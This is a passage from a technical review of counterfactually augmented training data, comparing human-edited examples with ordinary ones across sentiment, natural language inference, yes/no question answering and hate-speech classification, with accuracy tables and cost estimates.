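Kaushik and colleagues never tested, outside film reviews, the classifiers trained on all 19,000 original reviews, although a team with this data would most likely use that full training set. Schmaltz (2019), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, ran the missing comparison on a balanced set of 4,750 Twitter posts. Schmaltz kept BERT's weights fixed and trained a small network on top, using both a large, case-sensitive version of BERT and a smaller one that ignores case.

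| Training reviews | Large BERT | Smaller BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 77.8 | 75.7 |
| 1,700 originals and their edits | 64.2 | 73.5 |
| 1,700 edits and 1,700 unrelated originals | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| 19,000 originals | 72.0 | 68.5 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 edits | 66.9 | 72.6 |
| 1,700 edits and 17,300 unrelated originals | 76.5 | 76.9 |

In the size-matched comparison, the edits lowered accuracy by 13.6 points with the large model and 2.2 with the smaller one, the opposite of what Kaushik and colleagues found on Twitter. Schmaltz suspects that the classifier came to depend on the exact words the editors had changed, few of which appear in tweets with the same capitalisation. Schmaltz also left BERT's weights unchanged, which may matter because all the other BERT experiments here used fine-tuning. Schmaltz reports only one accuracy per training set, a weakness shared with the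 original paper.

Both models did worse on Twitter when trained on all 19,000 original film reviews than on 3,400, so using all the originals would not necessarily have been better than paying for edits. Adding the edits to the full set raised the smaller model's score by 4.1 points and lowered the large model's by 5.1.

Schmaltz also separated the edits from their originals by replacing the reviews that the editors had worked on with other originals. In all four comparisons on Twitter, classifiers trained on these unpaired edits did better than those trained on paired ones, the opposite of what we would expect if classifiers learn mainly by comparing the two versions of a review. On edited film reviews, the large model's accuracy rose from 88.7% with 3,400 originals to 95.7% with unpaired edits and 96.5% with paired ones, so most of that gain did not require pairs either.

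Schmaltz concludes that much of the benefit comes from the distinctive language of the edits, and that reviews from a second source might provide the same benefit. But the result does not rule out the balancing argument, because equal numbers of originals and edits balance a word like "horror" across positive and negative reviews even when the training data doesn't include the original of any edit.

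## Natural language inference with training sets of equal size

A year after Kaushik and colleagues published their edited inference pairs, Huang and colleagues tested whether training on them improves performance on MNLI. With training sets of equal size, the edited pairs gave no advantage over ordinary data. Huang and colleagues published the result in November 2020 at a workshop for negative results, and most later studies of the same pairs agree with it.

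### One model and three kinds of training set

Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, the smaller of the two standard versions of RoBERTa, on three kinds of data:

- all 8,300 pairs in the CAD training set (1,700 originals and 6,600 edits)
- 8,300 unedited pairs drawn at random from SNLI
- the 1,700 originals alone

They drew the unedited sample five times, because a single draw might be unusually good or bad. They also ran each round of training 20 times, each time with a random seed, one of three learning rates and one of two batch sizes. These settings can shift a model's accuracy by a few points, and researchers who tune them on one training set can favour it by accident. Comparing median results across many random settings avoids this.

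The main test was the MNLI validation set of about 20,000 pairs. Half of its premises come from the five kinds of text in MNLI's training data and half from five others, but all ten are new to a model trained on SNLI.

Huang and colleagues also used two diagnostic collections that target particular weaknesses. One consists of automatically generated "stress tests" for antonyms, numerical reasoning, word overlap, negation, length mismatch and spelling errors. The other is the diagnostic set of GLUE, a widely used collection of language tasks, and covers word meaning, sentence structure (who did what to whom), logic and background knowledge.

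Training on CAD gave higher median accuracy on MNLI than training on the originals alone, but no higher than training on an unedited sample of the same size. CAD and the unedited sample also performed about equally well in most of the diagnostic categories.

The exception was negation, where the model trained on CAD did worse than both the model trained on the unedited sample and the one trained on the originals alone. The second comparison is more surprising because the CAD training set contains all of those originals, so adding 6,600 correctly labelled pairs to them lowered accuracy.

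### How much new language an edit adds

Huang and colleagues counted the distinct n-grams (sequences of *n* consecutive words) in each training set to see how varied the sets were.

| Length of sequence | 8,300 unedited pairs | 8,300 CAD pairs | 1,700 originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| 2 words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| 3 words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| 4 words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

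CAD has about 70% as many distinct sequences of two, three or four words as an unedited set of the same size, because editors were told to change as little as possible. In the pair about the lady and her two children, for example, the editor changed "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. The original premise and hypothesis together contain 17 four-word sequences. The edited pair repeats the whole premise and most of the hypothesis, so it adds only two.

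Across the whole dataset, the 6,600 edits add 21,000 four-word sequences that don't appear in the originals, or about 3.2 per edit. If the originals are typical of SNLI, adding 6,600 new unedited pairs to a set of 1,700 would add about 38,700, or 5.9 per pair. By this measure, an edit adds a little over half as much new language as a new pair.

Huang and colleagues suggest that CAD may beat the originals on MNLI because it contains more varied language. They did not test this by varying the diversity of the language while holding the number of examples fixed. Diversity also can't be the whole explanation, because in their results the unedited sample has over 40% more four-word sequences than CAD yet gives no clear advantage on MNLI. Either the edits make up for their narrower language in some other way, or additional phrases matter less once a training set has enough of them.

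### The negation test

The negation stress test takes each MNLI validation pair and appends "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. The phrase is always true, so the correct label doesn't change. But a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will tend to label too many pairs as contradictions.

Huang and colleagues speculate that the edits strengthened an association between negation and contradiction already in the originals. They did not check the training data, but Joshi and He later did and found that, among hypotheses with negation words, a larger share are contradictions in CAD than in the originals.

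The appended phrase is odd English, so a model might fail the stress test because the wording is unfamiliar. Joshi and He therefore also tested RoBERTa on ordinary MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word but doesn't contradict the premise. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited SNLI pairs and 55.7% after training on an equal number of CAD pairs. On the stress test, the figures were 57.5% and 49.6%. The gap is nearly the same on ordinary sentences, so the odd wording probably doesn't explain it.

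### Later comparisons of equal size

Joshi and He also repeated the main comparison on MNLI, averaging over five runs. RoBERTa reached 73.8% with unedited pairs and 70.0% with CAD, whereas Huang and colleagues reported a tie. BERT scored about the same with both kinds of data. With training sets of under 2,000 examples, CAD gave better results than unedited pairs.

*PairCFR* includes the same comparison for three models, with results averaged over seven runs. Each cell below gives percent accuracy after training on unedited pairs, then after training on the same number of CAD pairs. The MNLI column gives the average over the two halves of the validation set.

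| Model | SNLI | MNLI | Negation test | Word-overlap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.9 → 73.5 | 58.4 → 59.7 | 41.0 → 35.4 | 50.8 → 54.7 |
| RoBERTa | 85.2 → 80.9 | 70.8 → 70.6 | 52.5 → 45.8 | 61.8 → 64.8 |
| Sentence-BERT | 77.0 → 71.6 | 54.9 → 57.3 | 45.2 → 35.1 | 48.3 → 54.9 |

RoBERTa did equally well on MNLI with either training set, which matches the original finding. The two weaker models gained 1.3 and 2.4 points, only slightly more than chance variation between runs could produce. All three models lost four to five points on ordinary SNLI pairs.

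RoBERTa's accuracy after training on CAD is almost the same in *PairCFR* (70.6%) as in Joshi and He's experiment (70.0%), but its accuracy after training on unedited pairs differs by three points. Whether the edits look harmless or harmful therefore depends on this baseline, which can vary with the choice of SNLI pairs and the training settings. Huang and colleagues' five samples and random settings are a good safeguard against this variation, so the tie they found is probably the safer estimate for RoBERTa.

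The negation result is more consistent. All three models in the table lost between 5 and 10 points, and BERT and Sentence-BERT ended up close to the one-third accuracy expected from guessing. Scores on this test vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 5.6 points, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all three models, given that two other research groups also found a drop.

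The word-overlap test helps to explain the drop. It also appends an odd, irrelevant phrase to each hypothesis, but this phrase, "and true is true", contains no negation. CAD raised the accuracy of all three models on this test by 3 to 7 points, so the edits don't make models worse at ignoring irrelevant phrases in general. The problem seems specific to negation words, as Huang and colleagues suspected.

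### Edits added to larger training sets

Two other studies added the human edits to a larger set of SNLI pairs. This comparison favours the edits because they also enlarge the training set, but the studies include larger models. *AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) started from 20,000 SNLI pairs, including the originals of the edited pairs. The table gives accuracy before and after adding the edits. The last column combines several stress tests.

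| Model | MNLI | Edited test pairs | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 63.4 → 66.2 | 61.3 → 70.9 | 54.6 → 57.7 |
| BERT-large | 69.7 → 69.9 | 66.8 → 73.9 | 60.9 → 61.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 75.6 → 75.9 | 68.3 → 75.6 | 67.1 → 64.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.2 → 82.0 | 73.6 → 78.5 | 67.8 → 72.1 |

Even with the additional data, two of the four models gained less than half a point on MNLI. RoBERTa-large gained 1.8 points, so larger models do not always benefit less. Wen and colleagues report one score per cell with no measure of variation, which makes differences this small hard to interpret.

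In *DISCO*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa-large on 100,000 SNLI pairs, with and without the CAD pairs. Adding these enlarged the training set by only 8%, so the extra quantity should matter little. On the harder part of MNLI, where a classifier that sees only the hypothesis fails, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 79.0% on one half and fell from 79.1% to 79.0% on the other. On QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, it fell from 73.4% to 72.8%.

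The edits had a larger effect on challenge sets, which are built so that a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues tested seven such sets, and accuracy rose on six by 0.8 to 6.1 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that CAD makes models less robust, but their only evidence for this is the negation category. The later results support the narrower claim that the edits make models worse at handling negation but often better at resisting other shortcuts.

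### Why edited test pairs give a better impression

In the original experiments, training BERT on CAD raised its accuracy on edited premises by 20 points compared with training on an equal number of unedited pairs. The same 8,300 CAD pairs give little or no advantage over unedited pairs on MNLI. These results are compatible because the first test uses edits like those in the training data, while MNLI tests generalization to a different dataset.

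The edited test pairs measure whether a model notices a small change that reverses the label. Training on CAD teaches this skill, and the same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits. Chen and colleagues measured the skill directly by counting a pair as correct only if the model labelled both the original and the edited version correctly. Training on CAD pairs raised this score from 59.1% to 63.6%, while accuracy on the harder part of MNLI hardly changed.

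MNLI measures transfer to new text, and it rarely repeats a hypothesis with a different premise and label. Its premises come from sources such as fiction and government reports, so a model also has to handle unfamiliar words and longer sentences. Training on minimal edits of photo captions helps very little with either.

Giving up shortcuts may also not raise a model's accuracy on MNLI. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for MNLI in much the same way as for SNLI, and they fell into some of the same habits. A classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on MNLI hypotheses alone still labelled about 53% of the test pairs correctly. A model that learns from SNLI to associate negation with contradiction will often be right on MNLI too, so removing the association could lose as much accuracy as it gains. But this can't fully explain the missing benefit, because the edits also brought little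 improvement on the harder part of MNLI, where such shortcuts fail.

### Limits of the negative result

Huang and colleagues tested one model of one size. Later studies extended the comparison to other models, but all of them used the same 6,600 edits, which one group of crowdworkers made under one set of instructions. These edits transfer poorly to MNLI, but edits made under better instructions or by experts might transfer better. Huang and colleagues suggest that experts could guide crowdworkers towards edits that target known shortcuts.

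The stopping point may also have slightly affected the results. Huang and colleagues decided when to stop each training run by checking accuracy on a validation set of the same kind as the training data. For CAD, this set included edited pairs, which resemble MNLI less than ordinary SNLI pairs do.

They left out HANS, the challenge set that *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced, because their models scored below 3% on it. HANS pairs a premise with a hypothesis made from the same words, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". A model that equates shared words with entailment gets pairs like this one wrong. Half of the HANS pairs are entailments, so a model that always answered "entailment" would score 50% overall, and the scores below 3% presumably cover only the other half.

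Scores this low don't show which training set is better, because every model fails almost completely. They are also unsurprising with 8,300 training pairs, since most of the models in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* failed after training on all 393,000 MNLI pairs. Chen and colleagues could make the comparison because their larger model and training set raised overall accuracy on HANS well above this floor. They measured 65.8% without the CAD pairs and 65.5% with them.

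## Question answering and the price of an edit

In natural language inference, the edited pairs worked about as well on MNLI as the same number of ordinary pairs. Whether this result counts against editing depends partly on price. If an edit costs a third as much as a new example, the same budget pays for a much larger training set, so editing is better value even when each edited example is only as useful as an ordinary one. Khashabi and colleagues tested this idea on yes/no questions.

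### Editing questions with a model's guidance

BoolQ consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. Khashabi and colleagues took about 4,000 of these questions and asked crowdworkers to edit each one to flip its answer. Workers could add or remove up to four terms, and the passage stayed the same. One original question was "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?", and the answer was no. Its edits included one about whether there was a season 3 and one about whether there would be no season 4, and the answer to both was yes.

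Workers edited each question until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had low confidence in the correct answer. The model didn't have to answer wrongly, and some of the final questions were still easy for it. The edited questions therefore tend to be hard for RoBERTa, which is also the model that Khashabi and colleagues later trained on them. Some of the benefit may come from selecting hard questions rather than from editing, and there is no unguided version of the dataset to compare. Kaushik and colleagues gave their editors no model feedback. Gardner and colleagues also kept models out of the editing of their contrast sets, because feedback from one model steers editors towards that model's weaknesses.

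Other workers then verified the questions in two steps. First, three people answered each question with "yes", "no" or "cannot be inferred from the paragraph" while looking at all the versions of it together. The researchers dropped questions without a clear majority or without an answer in the passage. Workers then answered each remaining question on its own, and the researchers dropped those on which the workers disagreed. This left 17,323 questions in 4,064 clusters, where a cluster is an original question and its edits. Clusters have a mean of 4.3 questions and a median of three. Some edits failed to flip the answer but stayed in the dataset with the answer the workers gave, so the labels within a cluster are less balanced than in the film reviews.

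People answered the edited questions about as accurately as the originals (89.4% versus 89.0%), but RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.1% on the originals to 68.7% on the edited questions. Part of that drop occurred because workers had used a RoBERTa model to find difficult edits.

### What a fixed budget buys

Khashabi and colleagues compared edits with new questions at the same cost, for different values of the cost ratio *r*. With a new question priced at one unit, *C* clusters of *c* questions each use up a budget *b* of:

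*b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) × *C*

The budget was 1,500 units, enough for 1,500 new questions and no edits. The table shows what it covers in clusters of four.

| Cost ratio *r* | Cost of a cluster | Clusters | Questions in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1,154 | 4,615 |
| 0.33 | 2.0 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 536 | 2,143 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 375 | 1,500 |

As edits get more expensive, the training set gets smaller and has fewer original questions. At *r* = 1, it is the same size as the unedited set but has only a quarter as many original questions.

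For each setting, Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on five random samples and averaged the results. They tested it on 339 BoolQ questions that experts had edited for Gardner and colleagues, 260 questions from MultiRC, and ordinary BoolQ questions. They report that at a cost ratio of 0.6, the edited training set gave about 9% higher accuracy on the expert edits and 4.5% higher accuracy on MultiRC, with little change on ordinary BoolQ. At a ratio of 0.33, the gains were about 10% and 5%. At a ratio of 1, the two kinds of training set performed about equally well.

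These numbers are approximate. The caption to the accuracy curves gives a gain of only 3 to 5% at a ratio of 0.6, which is hard to reconcile with the 9% in the abstract. A gain of 4.5 points on MultiRC amounts to about 12 questions, and the standard error of an accuracy near 75% on a test of that size is 2.7 points. Averaging over five training samples does not reduce this error. The expert-edited test is slightly larger, but its 339 questions come from only 70 originals, so they provide less evidence than 339 unrelated questions would.

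The gains at low cost ratios also combine two effects, the value of each edit and the larger size of the edited training set. The edited set has 43% more questions than the unedited set at *r* = 0.6, and twice as many at *r* = 0.33. Two further experiments help to separate these effects. In the first, Khashabi and colleagues fixed the training set at 3,700 questions and raised the maximum cluster size from one to four, which reduced the number of originals from 3,700 to 951. Cluster size made no difference on two of the three tests. In the second, they fixed the number of clusters at 1,000 and added edits, without counting their cost, until the training set had 4,000 questions. Accuracy rose with each addition, particularly on the expert edits and on ordinary BoolQ.

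An edit therefore seems to be worth about as much as a new question, and low prices help because the budget buys more questions. The gain is clear only at ratios of 0.6 or less, but this doesn't mean an edit is worth 0.6 of a new question, because tests this small could easily miss a smaller gain. At *r* = 0.8, the budget would buy about 1,765 questions, which is only 18% more data.

The results for the full datasets are more mixed. BoolQ's own training set has about 9,400 questions and the edited one, including its originals, has about 9,700, so the two are nearly the same size. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent.

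| Training questions | MultiRC | Expert-edited BoolQ | Ordinary BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 70.3 | 71.1 | 86.1 |
| Edited set | 76.5 | 69.3 | 78.6 |
| Both | 78.8 | 76.4 | 85.5 |

With the edited set, accuracy was 6.2 points higher on MultiRC, slightly lower on the expert edits and 7.5 points lower on ordinary BoolQ. This is almost the reverse of the budget experiments, where the expert edits showed the largest benefit. The MultiRC result is the most encouraging for editing, but the gain amounts to 16 questions. If an edit costs a third as much as a new question, the edited set would cost about half as much as BoolQ's own, and a team might accept some loss on ordinary questions for that saving. Training on both sets gave the best results on MultiRC and the expert edits, but used about twice as much data.

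### Two readings of the same tie

Khashabi and colleagues consider the roughly equal results at *r* = 1 good news for teams with few original questions. If training on 375 originals and their edits works as well as training on 1,500 independent questions, a team that can't collect more questions can edit the ones it has.

Huang and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence against editing. They point out that, at equal size and cost, unedited training sets did better than sets that were half originals and half edits. Their own natural language inference results also showed no advantage for edits at equal size. If new examples are available at the same price, there is no reason to prefer edits.

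The two groups have different kinds of teams in mind. The experiment with 1,000 clusters is the relevant one for a team that can't get more original questions, and edits clearly helped there. But Khashabi and colleagues simulated this shortage by drawing small samples from a large English dataset, and they did not test a language in which skilled editors are also scarce. They also warn that too many edits of one question may become so similar that they add little, which would limit how much a team with very few originals could gain from editing them.

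### What human edits have cost

Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per question for their edited dataset. They did not know what BoolQ had cost, so they assumed that a typical new question costs $0.60, which gives a cost ratio *r* of 0.33. The conclusion does not depend heavily on this guess, since *r* stays at or below 0.6 as long as a new question costs at least $0.33. But the $0.60 figure includes paying someone to write the question. BoolQ's questions came from Google users, so the main expense was finding passages and answers. Khashabi and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation may not apply to datasets built this way.

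Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and spent $10,778.14 in all. In pilots, workers took about five minutes to revise a review and four minutes to revise a sentence for inference. Each inference task asked for two edits of the same sentence, and judging by the total, the $0.65 appears to have covered both. On that assumption, 5,000 review edits and 5,000 inference tasks would have cost $6,500, and three checks of each of the 10,000 edited pairs would have cost $4,500, for a total of $11,000. Paying $0.65 for each inference edit would have brought the total to $14,250.

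An inference edit cost about 33 cents to write and 45 cents to check. Dividing the total cost by the roughly 11,500 edits in the final datasets gives 94 cents each, nearly five times what Khashabi and colleagues paid. Part of the difference is that Kaushik and colleagues paid for two edits of every review and kept only one. BoolQ questions are also short, and a worker could write several versions after reading the passage once.

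Gardner and colleagues report that experts took one to three minutes for most edits, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples, though the time varied greatly with the task. The table lists their time per edit where they report it, and otherwise the total hours divided by the number of edits.

| What the experts edited | Time per edit |
|---|---|
| A sentence about two photographs | 30 seconds |
| A question that requires counting or arithmetic | 1 minute |
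| A claim in a debate | 3 minutes |
| A question about who or what a passage refers to | 3 minutes |
| A sentence about the order of two events | 4 minutes |
| A film review | 7 minutes |
| A sentence with an ambiguous grammatical structure | 10 to 15 minutes |

Most of these times include checking. For the debate claims, one person took a minute to write an edit and two others took a minute each to decide on its label, so checking took more effort than writing, as it did for the inference edits.

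These figures don't give the cost ratio, because the researchers did not time people writing new examples for the same task. In sentiment analysis the ratio must be very high, because film reviewers attach star ratings to their reviews. Researchers can therefore get labelled originals almost for free, whereas an edit takes a paid worker five minutes.

### Editing and writing at the same speed

The best direct evidence on the ratio comes from inference. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) compared five ways of collecting sentence pairs. In the standard procedure, an annotator reads a premise and writes three hypotheses in empty boxes, one for each label. In two variants, the boxes already contained text to edit, either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from Wikipedia. The other variants used whole paragraphs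 as premises or added a second, contrasting premise.

Annotators took three to four minutes per prompt with all five procedures, although Bowman and colleagues had expected the pre-filled text to speed up the work by saving typing. Most of the time probably goes into thinking of a sentence that has the right relation to the premise, which the annotator has to do with or without pre-filled text. Huang and colleagues rely on these timings when they assume that edits and new examples take equally long.

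This task only loosely matches counterfactual editing. Bowman and colleagues' annotators started from an unlabelled sentence, could delete it, and did not have to keep their changes small, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' workers started from a finished pair and had to change its label. Kaushik's workers needed about two minutes per edit, while Bowman's annotators wrote three new hypotheses in three to four minutes, or little more than a minute each. Taken at face value, these times put *r* above 1, but Bowman's 19 annotators were professionals and may have been faster than crowdworkers.

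Bowman and colleagues also compared 8,500 training examples from each procedure. Editing reduced the clues that reveal the label. A classifier given only the hypothesis was 57.9% accurate on the standard data, 45.1% when annotators had edited a similar sentence and 40.4% when they had edited the premise. Editing the premise also largely removed the link between negation and contradiction, which suggests that editors do not always rely on "no" and "not".

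The edited data was cleaner but did not produce better models. Bowman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each dataset and then on the eight tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark. The average score was 72.2 after training on the standard data, compared with 70.3 and 69.6 for the two editing procedures. A second model, XLNet, also did best with the standard data, though by less than a point. More than half of RoBERTa's 2.6-point gap between the standard data and the edited premises comes from a single pronoun-resolution task, so the size of the loss is uncertain. There is no sign that editing saved time or improved transfer.

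### Language models as drafters

Language models have made drafting much cheaper, which shifts the human work to checking. In *Polyjuice*, an early example, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 to draft edits and paid crowdworkers only to label them. Workers took a median of 10 seconds per inference draft. After quality control, this came to about 36 seconds per usable draft, about 70% less than the two minutes needed for a handwritten edit. At the workers' rate of $2.50 for 15 minutes, each usable draft cost about 10 cents to label.

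Depending on the task, 40% to 63% of the drafts kept the original label. If a team needs edits that flip the label, 36 seconds per draft becomes 60 to 97 seconds per flipped example, and much of the time saving disappears. This affected Wu and colleagues less because they also trained on drafts that kept the label. Later models still have the problem. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) found that automatic edits often change too little to flip the label, and they recommend that people check them.

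Some edits need more checking than others. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo edit passages and questions for two reading-comprehension tests. They describe this as orders of magnitude cheaper than crowdsourcing. In one sample, an author judged 94% of the edits that removed a negation to be valid, but only 53% of those that added a reasoning step to a question. They still needed people to provide reliable answers, paying $1,744 for 1,242 answers, or $1.40 each.

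By 2026, a machine-written draft cost a few cents or less. *Learning More from Less* (2026) describes 10,000 charts, each edited by OpenAI's GPT-5 to change the answer to a question about it. The set cost about $427, or roughly 4 cents per pair, and people checked only 100 of the pairs. In *Task-Aware LLM Routing with Multi-Level Task-Profile-Guided Data Synthesis for Cold-Start Scenarios* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 17,880 new questions with answers for about $14.34, less than a tenth of a cent each.

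Cheap drafting therefore doesn't guarantee a low cost ratio, which depends on both prices. If people check every example, cheap drafting may even push the ratio towards 1. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a price of $0.083 per human hate-speech label, so three checks would cost about 25 cents. Drafting adds 4 cents for an edit and a tenth of a cent for a new question, which brings the totals to about 29 and 25 cents, a ratio of about 1.2. These prices come from different tasks, but the ratio will be close to 1 wherever both kinds of example need the same human check and the check costs far more than the draft.

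A team can avoid most of this expense by letting a model do the checking. The same hate-speech study puts the cost of a GPT-5.2 label at $0.001. Human edits then have to compete with very large amounts of machine-written data. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) made a similar cost-matched comparison for preference data, which record which of two responses is better. They estimated that a human example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one 1 to 2 cents. For training helpful assistants, synthetic data did at least as well at every shared budget from $100 to $1,000. But its benefit levelled off after a few hundred dollars, which they attribute to the quality of the data. Past that point, how much each further example improves the model matters more than its price.

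### How much the price explains

When edited examples only match new ones in performance, price can determine whether they are worth buying. BoolQ edits that work as well as new questions, one for one, are a good purchase if an edit costs 20 cents and a new question costs 60, but there is no reason to buy them if both cost the same. For inference, evidence from Bowman and colleagues suggests that an edit costs about as much as a new example or more, so the tie on MNLI gives a team no reason to pay for edits. For film reviews, editing would look worse in a comparison matched on cost than in those matched on size, because a team could use a nearly unlimited supply of free reviews instead of paying for a few thousand edits.

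Price cannot explain why edits fail to beat new examples in a size-matched comparison, because it doesn't affect what a model learns from an example. The lower MNLI accuracy that Joshi and He found for RoBERTa, and the 7.5-point loss on ordinary BoolQ, must come from the content of the edits or from the smaller number of originals. Cheaper edits could make up for such a loss only if accuracy keeps rising as a team buys more of them. On the negation test in inference, adding 6,600 edits to 1,700 originals lowered accuracy, so more edits of the same kind would probably hurt accuracy there even if they were free.

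## Hate speech and sexism classifiers

In inference and question answering, an edited example seems to help a pretrained model about as much as an ordinary one. The results look better for abusive language. In one comparison using training sets of the same size, replacing some of the original posts with edited ones raised BERT's score on unfamiliar posts about sexism by ten points. But this also more than doubled the share of harmless posts mentioning gender that BERT flagged as sexist. People who report abuse or talk about their own lives often name the groups that abusers target, so platforms that use such classifiers to decide which posts to remove could wrongly remove theirs.

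### Two edited datasets

Most of this evidence comes from two collections. *Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes the first, which contains tweets and 764 statements from psychological questionnaires about sexist attitudes. Some tweets came from older datasets. Others contained the phrase "call me sexist, but", which the researchers removed before labeling. Five crowdworkers rated each text against detailed definitions of sexism. They judged only 183 of 678 tweets from one older "sexist" dataset to be sexist, and 278 of 678 from another.

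Crowdworkers then edited the sexist texts until they were no longer sexist but still made sense. In an example from Samory and colleagues, a worker could edit "women are usually not as smart as men" by deleting "not" or replacing "smart" with "tall". Workers produced about 2,200 edits of 1,300 texts, at 20 cents each. Raters still found 2.3% of the edits sexist, and the researchers discarded those. Nobody edited non-sexist texts to make them sexist.

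For the second collection, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, paid 20 trained annotators £16 an hour to write hateful and harmless posts over four rounds. In each round, the annotators tried to write posts that a RoBERTa classifier would mislabel, and they saw its label immediately. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the new posts before the next round.

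From the second round on, half the entries were edits that flipped the label of an original post, in either direction. Annotators made these edits without feedback from the classifier. They often changed the target (from black people to the local council, for example), changed the sentiment, negated the attack, or quoted a hateful remark to comment on it. Another annotator checked each edit, and experts settled the doubtful cases. The full dataset has 41,255 entries, including about 15,000 edits.

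Vidgen and colleagues tested their classifiers on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short posts covering 29 kinds of hateful and harmless language. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. The later classifiers also learned from thousands of new original posts, so the increase doesn't show how much the edits contributed. The test was also not fully independent, because in the second round the researchers gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, similar to those HateCheck targets.

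### Results on unfamiliar posts

In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of the edits. They used both collections and the film reviews from Kaushik and colleagues. For each task, they trained BERT and a logistic regression classifier, which adds up a weight for every word, on two datasets of equal size. One contained only originals. In the other, edits made up half of the data for sentiment and hate speech and a quarter for sexism, where edits replaced half of the non-sexist posts. The test sets contained no edited examples.

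The out-of-domain tests used tweets from other datasets. Sen and colleagues report macro F1, a score from 0 to 1. For one class, F1 combines precision *P* (the share of posts labeled as that class that belong to it) and recall *R* (the share of posts in that class that are labeled correctly) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Macro F1 is the average over the two classes. On a balanced test, random guessing scores about 0.5. Each cell below gives the average score over five runs, first after training on originals only, then after training on originals and edits.

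| Task | BERT, in domain | BERT, out of domain | Logistic regression, in domain | Logistic regression, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.86 → 0.81 | 0.58 → 0.74 |
| Sexism | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.56 → 0.66 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.92 → 0.72 | 0.49 → 0.57 |

Training on edited examples lowered every in-domain score and raised every out-of-domain score. BERT's out-of-domain score rose by only two points for sentiment and three for hate speech, similar to the gains later reruns found for sentiment on Twitter. Its score for sexism rose much more, but from 0.56, which is little better than guessing. Most of that gain came from the sexist class, where F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.62.

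The in-domain scores for hate speech are suspiciously high. A logistic regression classifier can't represent how words combine, yet it reached 0.92 after training on the original posts. Its weights suggest that it used a shortcut, relying on words that signal the opposite of what they do in ordinary posts. The strongest sign of hate speech was "love", and the strongest sign of a harmless post was a swear word. Annotators were trying to fool a classifier, so they presumably wrote hateful posts in friendly language and harmless posts full of swearing.

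When the model was also trained on edits, neither word was among the 20 strongest signs of its class. This is what the balancing argument implies, since an editor can make a hateful post harmless without removing "love". But some of the benefit for hate speech may then come from correcting a fault that adversarial writing introduced. Ordinary posts from a platform would not have this fault, so a team that starts with them might gain less.

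Sen and colleagues also automatically replaced some words in the in-domain test posts with synonyms. They conclude that this hurt the classifiers trained on edits no more than the others. Their table supports the conclusion for sentiment and sexism, where BERT lost four points when trained on edits and six when trained without them. For hate speech, however, it lost eight points with edits and two without.

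### Edits that change the concept itself

Sen and colleagues suspected that some edits were more useful than others, and sorted them into two groups. Construct-driven edits change the words that express the concept a classifier is supposed to detect (the "construct"). They took these words to be emotional words for sentiment, gender words for sexism, and identity terms for hate speech. Construct-agnostic edits are all the others, such as adding a negation or a hedge like "maybe".

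They sorted the edits with a program that compared each original with its edited version, extracted the words that the editor had added or deleted, and looked them up in a word list for each category. An edit could fall into several categories. The table shows the share of edits in each.

| Task | Emotional words | Gender words | Identity terms | Negation | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 98% | 11% | 3% | 75% | 39% |
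| Sexism | 18% | 79% | 15% | 10% | 1% |
| Hate speech | 55% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 13% |

79% of the sexism edits are construct-driven, but only 23% of the hate speech edits are. The researchers checked 100 edits by hand and found that the program had sorted 89 correctly. It missed misspelled slurs and edits that distanced the writer from a hateful remark, for example by presenting it as graffiti the writer had seen.

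The figure for hate speech may be too low for another reason. The list for that task consisted of slurs and other hateful terms, but many edits replace an ordinary group name. In one pair, the editor changed "immigrants" to "my brother". This changes the target of the hate, but the program would count the edit as construct-driven only if the list included one of those words. Misclassified edits like this would blur the difference between the two groups of edits.

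Sen and colleagues then trained BERT with construct-driven edits only, with other edits only, or with equal numbers of each. They left out sentiment because almost all of its edits are construct-driven. For the other tasks, they had too few edits of some kinds to fill half of the training set, so edits made up only 10% to 20% of it.

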